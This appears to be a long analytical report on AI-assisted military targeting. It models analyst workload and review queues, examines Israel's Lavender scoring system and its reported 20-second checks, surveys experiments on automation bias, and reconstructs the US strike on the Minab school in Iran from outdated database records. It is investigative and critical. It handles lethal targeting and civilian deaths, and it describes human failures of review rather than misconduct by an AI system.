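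| 5,000 a day, Maven's reported capacity | 12,500 | 1,563 | 5,000 |
| 4.4 analyst-hours each, from the vetting and classroom times | 4,400 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 7.5 analyst-hours each, the low end of the assumed desk times | 7,500 | 938 | 1,000 |
| 4.4 analyst-hours each plus three people watching live | 76,400 | 9,550 | 1,000 |
| 8 sensor-hours each | 2,500 | 313 | 334 |
| 168 sensor-hours each, enough to see one full week | 2,500 | 313 | 7,000 |
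| Ten targets in each view | 2,500 | 313 | 100 |

The number of analysts needed depends most on whether people watch the video live. Software that picks out the moments when something moves could remove most of those 72 hours per target. If an analyst then needed one hour to review the clips, each nomination would take 5.4 hours in total, and 675 people would need to be on duty instead of 9,550. This is probably the largest reduction in labor that software can offer, provided it does not miss movement such as that of the child in the yard.

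The number of orbits depends on the length of the watch and on how close together the targets are. Ten buildings in one naval base can share a camera, but ten apartments in different districts can share one only if it covers a wide area in enough detail. Even with ten targets in every view, the staff would need 100 orbits, about twice as many as the Air Force flew in 2011. Some targets need no new video, and if only one nomination in ten needed the full watch, the requirement would also fall to 100 orbits.

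The work that wrong nominations create depends on how quickly reviewers can reject them. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. If reviewers could dismiss 600 of the 1,000 nominations in ten minutes each, for example because a supposed launcher is clearly a bus, they would spend 100 hours on those and 1,000 on the other 400. This would take 138 people instead of 313. But many wrong nominations look right until someone checks them, and these take as long to reject as a good one takes to confirm. The proportion of wrong nominations can also change quickly. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed, and that developers later improved it.

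The preparations for the Iran war provide a rough check on the number of hours budgeted. According to the Israeli military, the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. By March 11 the two countries had struck about 8,900 targets. At 2.5 hours each, those targets would have taken about 22,000 analyst-hours, and at 7.5 hours, about 67,000. "Thousands" sounds like less than either figure, but it is a spokesman's phrase. It may also leave out the decades of earlier American work on Iran and the targets added during the war.

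### Preparing targets in advance

A staff can avoid much of the daily load by checking planned targets before a war begins. Twenty people making a total of 64 checks a day could check 1,000 targets in 16 working days. A force can then strike all 1,000 on the first morning without having rushed any checks, so a high number of strikes in one day isn't in itself evidence of poor review.

The evidence gets older while the targets wait. If updating each file took half an hour, the same 20 people would need three days for the whole list, just when the commander is adding to it. The Washington Post reported that staffs added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack on Iran. Three people familiar with American vetting told the newspaper that older targets may not have received an updated review, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Meanwhile, the United States was sending in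 more analysts to vet targets.

Once the prepared targets run out, staffs have to check new ones as fast as they arrive. Manson pointed out to Bateman that many of the targets in Iran would be moving and might not have been on any list. Staffs can't check those targets months ahead.

### How queues form

Even a staff with enough people on average will sometimes have more nominations than it can handle at once. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer who takes nominations in order. They arrive at random, and the time each check takes also varies at random around an average. If ρ is the load, meaning the share of the time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a check starts is

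average wait = average checking time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The fraction on the right is the average number of nominations ahead of a new arrival, including the one being checked. Each takes one checking time on average, so the average wait is 4 checking times at 80 percent load and 19 at 95 percent.

If reviewers take turns at one desk around the clock and a check averages 2.5 hours, the desk can handle 9.6 nominations a day. The last two columns give the share of nominations whose check finishes more than 24 or 72 hours after the nomination arrives.

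| Load | Nominations a day | Average wait | Later than 24 hours | Later than 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 2.5 hours | 1% | Almost none |
| 80% | 7.7 | 10 hours | 15% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 8.6 | 22.5 hours | 38% | 6% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 47.5 hours | 62% | 24% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 247.5 hours | 91% | 75% |

Going from 80 to 95 percent takes fewer than two extra nominations a day, but it raises the average wait from 10 hours to almost two days. The 24-hour limit matters because staffs usually handle sudden targets within the current 24 hours, and the 72-hour limit matches the cycle CSET describes for planning each day's air sorties. CSET suggests AI tools could make it possible to revisit that timeline. A shorter cycle would help against moving targets but leave less time for checks that have to wait for a camera.

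Real staffs have more than one reviewer, which shortens the wait considerably. If 20 reviewers draw from a single list at 95 percent load, with the other assumptions unchanged, the average wait is about three-quarters of the time one check takes, or just under two hours, because a difficult case doesn't hold up every file behind it. The benefit disappears if each reviewer has a separate list, or if every file needs the one lawyer on duty. It also shrinks when nominations arrive in bursts, as they might after an attack or when a new batch of satellite images comes in.

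Checking urgent nominations first makes the others wait longer. If the less urgent ones include fixed buildings with old files, the evidence that most needs rechecking will get older.

When nominations arrive faster than the staff can check them, the backlog keeps growing and has no stable average. Twenty people who can check 64 a day and receive 100 fall behind by 36 every day. After 30 days they have 1,080 unchecked nominations, or almost 17 days of work. If they received 1,000 a day, they would be 6,552 behind after one week. Pooling the work or ordering it better can't fix this, because the staff don't have enough hours to check every nomination.

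Formal vetting has a similar capacity problem. The number of open cases equals the number that arrive each working day multiplied by the working days each one takes. If 1,000 candidates entered vetting every working day and each took the standard ten working days, the agencies would have 10,000 cases open at once, in 500 batches of 20.

### What happens when reviewers speed up

People's working speed changes with their workload, but the queueing model assumes that a check takes as long on a busy day as on a quiet one. In *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (2009), Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch used hospital records to study staff who move patients and teams that perform heart and chest surgery. Both groups worked faster when the load rose, but long periods of overload eventually slowed them down. Among the surgical patients, more overwork was associated with a higher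 risk of death. These are observational data from a very different job, but they suggest that a targeting staff could handle a busy day more easily than a busy month.

A small experiment on medical images is closer to an analyst's work. In 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues reported that five radiologists reading abdominal CT scans made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at their normal pace, then in 16 of 60 at twice that pace. It was a pilot study, and radiologists are trained for a task with much better images and much clearer feedback than targeting has.

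If target reviewers behaved in the same way, the 20-person staff could double its output from 64 checks a day to 128 by working twice as fast, but the number of checks with a serious miss would rise from about 6 to about 34. The daily report would show only the higher output. The prison-camera experiments that RAND reviewed suggest that dividing reviewers' attention would also increase misses.

The absence of a backlog is weak evidence that a staff is keeping up. At 2.5 hours each, the 37,000 people on Lavender's list would have taken 20 reviewers about 578 days. At the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each, the same reviewers would have finished in a little over ten hours. An auditor can divide the staff hours on the duty roster by the number of targets in the approval log to find the most time that the staff could have spent on an average target. If the result is nine minutes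 and the files record full identifications, the auditor should question whether the staff did that work.

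## What review is reduced to when nominations exceed capacity

A staff with nine minutes for each target can't do checks that take hours, but it still has to approve or reject the nominations, so it will usually replace the full check with a quicker one.

The pressure to do so can come from political leaders. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a newspaper's account of an Israeli cabinet exchange two days into the war in Gaza. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the general replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. At an assumed 2.5 analyst-hours per target, 20 analysts would have needed about 55 working days to check the other 3,500.

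### Five cheaper substitutes

Reviewers can read the software's summary, test one easy attribute, accept every score above a threshold, rely on a category a commander has approved in advance, or audit a sample. The table shows the labor each option requires for a list of 37,000 people, the size Lavender's list reportedly reached. The two minutes for reading a summary and the 2.5 hours for a full check are assumptions, and the 20 seconds is an Israeli officer's own figure.

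| Method | Analyst-hours for 37,000 names | Errors it can catch | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the software's summary | About 1,230, at two minutes each | Old dates and contradictions visible in the summary | A signature for every name, but no source files opened |
| Test one attribute | About 206, at 20 seconds each | Errors that change that attribute | A signature for every name, with the same reason for nearly every rejection |
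| Accept scores above a threshold | Almost none | Wrong names that the software scored low | A software setting, and approvals in large batches |
| Approve a category in advance | Almost none, after the legal work | Mistakes about whether the law allows attacks on that category | One order that thousands of files cite |
| Audit a sample of 400 | 1,000, at 2.5 hours each | Errors among the 400, and a high error rate in the list | A report with the names, the method and the result |
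| Full check | 92,500, at 2.5 hours each | Most errors, if reviewers use independent evidence | Sources, dates and findings for every name |

A reviewer who only reads a summary or tests one attribute still leaves a signature and a time against every name, so the approval log can look the same as it would after full checks. An auditor can tell the difference from access logs, which record the files the reviewer opened, or from the time between signatures. Signatures 20 seconds apart rule out a full check, unless the reviewer did the work earlier and signed the names as a batch.

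Approving a category can involve serious legal work. Lawyers might spend a week on whether the law allows attacks on an armed group's drivers and cooks, and reach a sound answer, without learning anything about whether a particular man belongs to the group. A score threshold doesn't settle that either, because a man who bought a militant's old phone may score as high as the militant did.

Quick tests are tempting because they remove the first errors with little labor. Suppose that 3,700 of the 37,000 names are wrong and that one wrong name in ten belongs to a woman. A staff that checks only whether each target is male removes 370 wrong names in 206 hours, or one every 33 minutes. A full check that caught every error would take 25 hours per error removed. But the quick test leaves 3,330 men wrongly on the list, and repeating it won't find any of them.

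### Lavender

Before the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers had to complete a long process called "incrimination" before the army could kill someone at home. An officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, found his address and contact details, and worked out when he was home. The target lists held a few dozen names. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes what replaced this process, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war.

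After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target of this kind, regardless of rank. It had approved a whole category in advance, and it needed to find tens of thousands of junior members whom Israel hadn't routinely tracked.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that the software starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else's data resemble theirs. Officers can then set a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that could raise a score in a system like this. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses,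 as civilians fleeing a war also do.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of them. The army then approved general use of the lists. From then on, the officers said, nobody had to examine why the software had picked a junior target or look at the raw intelligence. The only remaining check was to confirm that the target was male, because the military wings have no women, and an officer could do this by listening to the target's voice.

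A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. Checking that the target was male could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake. But according to B., most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and that man would pass the check. The software also flagged police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants and people who happened to share a militant's name and nickname.

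Judging by B.'s own numbers, a shortage of hours doesn't seem to be the only reason the check was so short. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. An officer with an eight-hour shift and no other duties could have spent eight minutes on each. B. probably did have other duties, but the army also seems to have stopped asking for more than a brief check.

According to two officers, the army lowered its threshold when it ran short of people to attack. One of them, B., said that his superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days without enough high-scoring names the army attacked people with lower scores. The list reached 37,000 names at its peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software flagged more police and civil defense workers. The other officer said that he once added about 1,200 names, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when people came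 home, because the number of attacks had fallen.

The officers described a similar shortcut for civilian casualties. For each junior target, the army reportedly set a fixed number of civilians that an attack was allowed to kill, instead of weighing each case. One officer put the limit at 15 and another at 20. B. said it later fell to five, which ruled out many attacks on family homes, and then rose again. An auditor would find the same limit in many files, regardless of the target.

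Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time. B. said he trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can impair judgment, but comparing the tool with human analysts would require the analysts' error rate on the same names, which doesn't appear to be public.

### The Israeli military's account

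The Israeli military denies that it worked this way. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently examine each target. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and said its procedures require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each target.

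Part of the denial is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and choosing a threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the lecture describes either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. So the Israeli military had at least one system that predicted who was a militant, whatever the name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the military doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

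It is harder to judge whether analysts examined each target. The IDF describes what its directives require, and the officers describe what they did, so the rule could have been strict even if officers spent only 20 seconds on a target. But the officers also say the army dropped the requirement for junior targets, which directly contradicts the IDF. The written order, if there was one, would settle that dispute, but it doesn't appear to be public.

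The officers had first-hand knowledge, and several described their own conduct unflatteringly. They are also anonymous, and all spoke to the same investigation. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, but a follow-up article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers", which makes the evidence sound broader than it is.

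In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the Washington Post and write that reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Commanders who accept a confidence level have chosen a threshold, but the disagreement is about how much checking the officers did on the names above it.

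More testimony has since appeared in a documentary by Abraham and Szor, which they introduce in *‘NAZA’* (2026). The film's title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026) describes the film as Israeli military testimony on AI targeting and civilian deaths. Abraham also wrote the 2024 report, so the film isn't an independent investigation. RUSI argues that outsiders can't fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

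There is good evidence that scores and thresholds were used. The claim that officers checked only whether the target was male is plausible, and more than one officer described doing this, but nobody outside the military can say how many officers worked that way or for how long. The 20-second figure comes from one man's description of his own work.

### What a sample can and can't establish

The sample of several hundred names was the most careful check in the whole account. If reviewers check *n* names and find that a share *p* of them is correct, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

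1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 90 percent of the names in a sample of 400 are correct, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The true accuracy of the list is then probably between 87 and 93 percent, so a list of 37,000 would contain between about 2,600 and 4,800 wrong names. A good estimate therefore takes 1,000 analyst-hours, about 1 percent of the time needed to check everyone.

The table assumes that exactly 10 percent of the names are wrong and that reviewers recognize every wrong name they check.

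| Names checked | Analyst-hours | Margin around 90% | Wrong names found | Wrong names left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 5.9 points | 10 | 3,690 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 40 | 3,660 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | 1.5 points | 160 | 3,540 |
| 37,000 | 92,500 | None | 3,700 | 0 |

Quadrupling the sample halves the margin of error but hardly changes the number of wrong names left. Each unchecked person still has about a one in ten chance of being listed by mistake, and sampling does not identify which of them were. Even if reviewers found no errors among 400 names, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75 percent, or some 280 people.

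An officer told Abraham that the protocol was to go ahead because the machine was "statistically" fine. A sample can support that claim about the list as a whole, but not about any one man on it. A sample is more useful for deciding whether to use the software at all, and a commander could just as reasonably have refused to use it because of a 10 percent error rate.

The result also applies only to the threshold the staff tested. Suppose the audited list had 20,000 names and was 90 percent accurate, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names that were only 60 percent accurate. The longer list would contain 8,800 wrong names and be 76 percent accurate, while officers went on quoting 90 percent. Abraham doesn't say which threshold the Israeli sample tested, or whether anyone repeated the test after the threshold moved. Accuracy could also fall over time, because people in Gaza kept changing phones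 and homes.

The reviewers' findings depend on what they counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the reviewers defined a Hamas operative that loosely, they would have counted the nomination of a civil defense worker as correct. They would also have missed errors in any database that both they and the software relied on.

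A staff can get more from a sample by recording why each wrong name was wrong. Suppose 100 of the 400 sampled names depended mainly on a phone link, and 30 of the 40 errors were among them. If the whole list followed the same pattern, the staff could fully check only the quarter of names that depended mainly on phone links. This would take about 23,000 analyst-hours, compared with 92,500 for the whole list, and would remove three-quarters of the errors.

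### Experiments on trusting machine advice

Even a reviewer who has time to look at the evidence may accept the software's recommendation without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Human Rights Watch warns that pressure to produce many targets quickly makes this bias worse.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments using simulated drone missions, with 135 and 423 participants. In each round, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds apiece, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

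When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. The share of correct answers fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. The robot had said in its introduction that it could make mistakes, and its advice was worthless. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it initially.

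Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that future studies should use trained people. Participants also had only a fading memory to go back to. A targeting analyst is in a similar position if they read only the software's summary, but not if they reopen the images.

In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants could verify the advice they were given. Over-reliance on that advice varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate what they know.

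In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which might be wrong, and the person could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent.

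Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, they used a model to estimate that cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and civilians had an 18.2 percent chance. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust, because people whose first answer already matched the advice had no reason to switch and may have been counted as rejecting it.

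The cadets' results are encouraging, though they weren't under orders to produce more targets. They were also better at the task than the civilians, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent, although the model adjusts for this. People followed bad advice much less often than in Holbrook's experiments, perhaps because they could compare the picture with a guide, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

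*Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 experiment on AI assistance in pathology, found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its consequences more severe. It also found that performance without AI dropped sharply under time pressure, and that the drop was less evident when people had AI help. A hurried reviewer may therefore do better on average with software than without it, but still make worse mistakes when the software is wrong.

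Experts doing their own work seem less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers judging matters in which they had no stake. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on suitable tasks, and the studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

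That should reassure a command that rewards careful review, but an analyst whose superiors shout for more targets has some of the same incentives as an online worker paid by the task. Accurate software may add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. B. gave a similar reason for the short check, saying that officers had checked more at first and stopped after Lavender kept "getting it right".

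Rejecting a machine's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Whether saved time goes into checking

A command can use the hours that software saves to check targets or to produce more of them. RUSI accepts that AI could refine targeting, and the IDF says its tools help analysts gather and analyze intelligence before they do their own examination.

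A hypothetical staff has 1,000 analyst-hours a week. It spends eight hours gathering information on each target and two hours checking it, until software cuts the gathering to two hours.

| What the staff does | Targets a week | Checking hours per target | Total checking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the software | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Puts all saved time into checking | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Splits the saved time | 200 | 3 | 600 |
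| Puts all saved time into more targets | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Also shortens each check | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |

A spokesman for the staff that handles 250 targets could truthfully say that analysts now spend two and a half times as many hours on checking, even though no target gets more time than before. An auditor therefore needs the hours per target, because the total doesn't show how much checking each one gets.

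The little public evidence suggests that the time saved went toward higher output. B., who said that his 20-second check "saved a lot of time", described a staff under constant pressure for more names. The American officer who said that Maven let him sign off on targets faster was also describing a shorter review of each one. RUSI interprets the evidence from Gaza as showing that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. None of this evidence measures how a whole staff spent its day, and a command that had used the time well might have kept the proof secret.

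Such a command could make its case with logs from before and after it adopted the software. The logs would need to include the time spent on each target, the source files that reviewers opened and their reasons for rejecting nominations. The command could also add known false nominations to the queue, without telling reviewers, and count how many they caught.

When someone has audited a sample of the nominations for accuracy, the number of rejections is a simpler test of how thorough the review was. If a list of 37,000 names is 90 percent accurate, a thorough review should reject about 3,700 of them. If the log has only 400 rejections, reviewers caught at most about 11 percent of the errors, however many hours they recorded.

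## The Minab school strike: a re-check that was called for and not made

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country, during lessons. The building had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. American target data still placed it inside the base about ten years after a fence had gone up between them. The databases reportedly displayed warnings that the information needed rechecking, and commanders approved the target anyway. This differs from Gaza, where, by the officers' account, the army stopped asking for a full check of junior targets.

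Much of this account comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. The satellite images are firmer evidence, since anyone can examine them.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL. The Washington Post's analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. In images from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard.

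By 2019, an American analyst had noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database staffs use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without updating that database. Twenty-five senators repeated these press reports in a July 13 letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026). In a separate letter on a U.S. Senate site, Tim Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

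The public accounts don't describe what those later reviewers looked at. If they read only the database entry, they made the same mistake as the reviewers of the Belgrade target.

Official target data are still in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) plans to replace it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old.

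CNN's sources said the site's record was more than ten years old, while The Decoder cites The New York Times as saying the images were seven years old. Both can be true if the written description was older than the images. But an image from 2019 should already have shown the fence, the entrance and the play area. If the staff had such an image, they could have found the error without a newer one.

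It isn't clear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which American rules leave optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Vetting might not have helped much if the agencies had relied on their existing files, because the DIA, one of the four agencies that vote, had supplied the outdated data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works from images, would have had a better chance of noticing the fence.

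### The strike and the death toll

Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from DIA data, according to a preliminary inquiry that The New York Times described in March in an article the Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The first air strikes in Iran began at 9:45 on the morning of the school strike. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Accounts of the number of missiles differ. AP (2026) says at least one struck the school, Airwars (2026) says at least two, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says three hit the compound while between 170 and 264 students were present.

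Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters reported in May that Iranian officials put the number of children and teachers killed at more than 175. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and Airwars' is close to it, though the two may share sources. In July, AP reported that nobody had yet established a full list of the dead.

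The missiles probably went where Central Command sent them. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that American forces had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentionally targeting a school building. In the quoted passage of its report, the mission accuses the United States of an "indiscriminate attack", which is a different charge. Someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. According to Crust News, the mission also called the school "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not find the report credible.

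If the missiles hit their intended aimpoint, neither better guidance nor a smaller warhead aimed at the same classrooms would have saved the children.

### Which records analysts updated first

According to a CNN report of July 7 that cited three people familiar with the decisions, analysts had thousands of targets to update before the war and could not finish in time. They began with the records they considered most urgent, which were moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to American forces. They left fixed facilities for later and had not reached the entry for the base at Minab when the war began. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* summarizes the CNN report at length. A Chinese summary, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), gives missile launchers and aircraft as examples of the urgent group and adds that Pentagon leaders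 kept pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterward.

Both MIDB and MARS showed that the information needed updating before use. A target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

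Putting launchers and aircraft first was sensible because they can kill American troops and information about their locations goes out of date within hours. A building stays put, so its record can be updated later, but the attack on it should then wait too. Central Command instead attacked the building about an hour after the first strikes, even though its record was last in line for updating. The Joint Chiefs require fixed sites to be taken off the list once their intelligence passes the command's age limit. Doing that would have let analysts keep the same order of work without anyone attacking a site they hadn't reached.

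The reason for attacking the base quickly doesn't apply to a building on the other side of a fence. A commander could argue that the first hour was the best time to attack the base, before its crews could move missiles or boats. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle reported. But if Central Command thought before the war that the base could launch cruise missiles, it posed the kind of threat that analysts were supposed to update first.

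The warnings may also have been too general to be useful. If thousands of records displayed the same message about old information, an officer couldn't use it to tell which building had become a school and which was still a barracks. Someone who has seen the message on all the other targets that day may stop treating it as information about this one. That would help to explain the decision, although an officer could still have asked for a list of flagged buildings and sent analysts to look at them.

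CNN's account depends on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the warnings or a log of who dismissed them. The account is consistent with what The Washington Post's sources said in March about the review of older targets. An investigator with access to the database could probably check the account in a day, because a system that requires a senior officer's approval ought to record who gave it and when.

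### Civilian-harm staff

Cuts under Hegseth before the war reduced Central Command's team of ten specialists in preventing civilian casualties to one full-time employee, according to Harici's summary of CNN's reporting. NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), put the cut to civilian-harm teams at 90 percent. That matches a drop from ten to one, though NPR may have meant teams across the whole military. These specialists' work included checking targets and no-strike lists, so they were among the people most likely to ask about a school.

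At eight hours per person, the team's combined working time fell from 80 hours a day to 8. Even the full team could not have prepared every target for the opening attack, and nobody can show that any of the nine people no longer on the team would have opened this file. But they worked outside the group that was under pressure to produce targets, so they were well placed to object to one.

The shortage began well before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both remarks are fair, because a shortage of targeteers makes verification harder, but a command can still choose to attack fewer targets.

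### What is known about AI's part

Nobody has shown publicly that software proposed the school as a target. The record is older than the Maven program, which the Pentagon started in 2017, so Maven can't have made the original mistake. But it could have repeated it, because any program that drew on the official database would have found a naval facility there. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It doesn't appear to be public whether the school was among them.

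In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI tools had played a part, but that officials thought the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

By September the reported findings had changed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to that summary, the officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to a strike that killed at least 123 children. The newsletter's headline overstates these findings, since AI is only one of the four causes it lists. According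 to Crust News, Bloomberg reported again on October 15 that the review blamed overreliance on AI, along with the intelligence and the images.

The earlier and later reports don't necessarily conflict. Officials in March may have meant that no program malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, while "overreliance" describes how people used a program's output. Perhaps they assumed that someone had checked the contents of a neatly assembled target file, or perhaps the software let staff put together more targets than they could review. Erfan writes that the AI system did work that used to take human analysts hours, which fits either explanation. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell which happened, or whether better use of the same software would have caught the error.

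Whether a program or a person first proposed the target matters less than it may seem in judging the check. Either would have passed on the same database's false description, and a reviewer had to look outside that database to discover the error. The case is good evidence of what happens when nobody consults another source, but weak evidence of how often AI nominates the wrong building.

### The cost of looking again

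Semafor's sources said an internet search could have prevented the strike, and Semafor notes that Reuters found the school in business listings. The times below are estimated, not measured, and assume a trained analyst with access to the files.

| Check | Estimated analyst time | Likely result for this building |
|---|---|---|
| Read the warning on the record | 1 minute | The information is old, but nothing shows what has changed |
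| Search other intelligence tools for the site | 5–15 minutes | The 2019 note, if the analyst can open that tool |
| Compare the record with a recent image | 10–20 minutes | A fence, a separate entrance and people in the yard |
| Search the web and online maps around the coordinates | 10–15 minutes | A school |
| Correct the record and alert the approving officer | 10–15 minutes | The building comes off the list until someone resolves the conflict |
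| Total | 36–66 minutes | |

Checking the image and searching the web together take 20 to 35 minutes. The check requires no new sensor-hours if an archive already holds a recent image, as one probably did. Even an image from December 1 would have been 89 days old on the day of the strike, just within the Joint Chiefs' 90-day limit for images used in damage estimates. If the archive had nothing recent, a staff could have ordered a satellite image. That might have delayed the check by a few days, but it would have added little work for the analyst.

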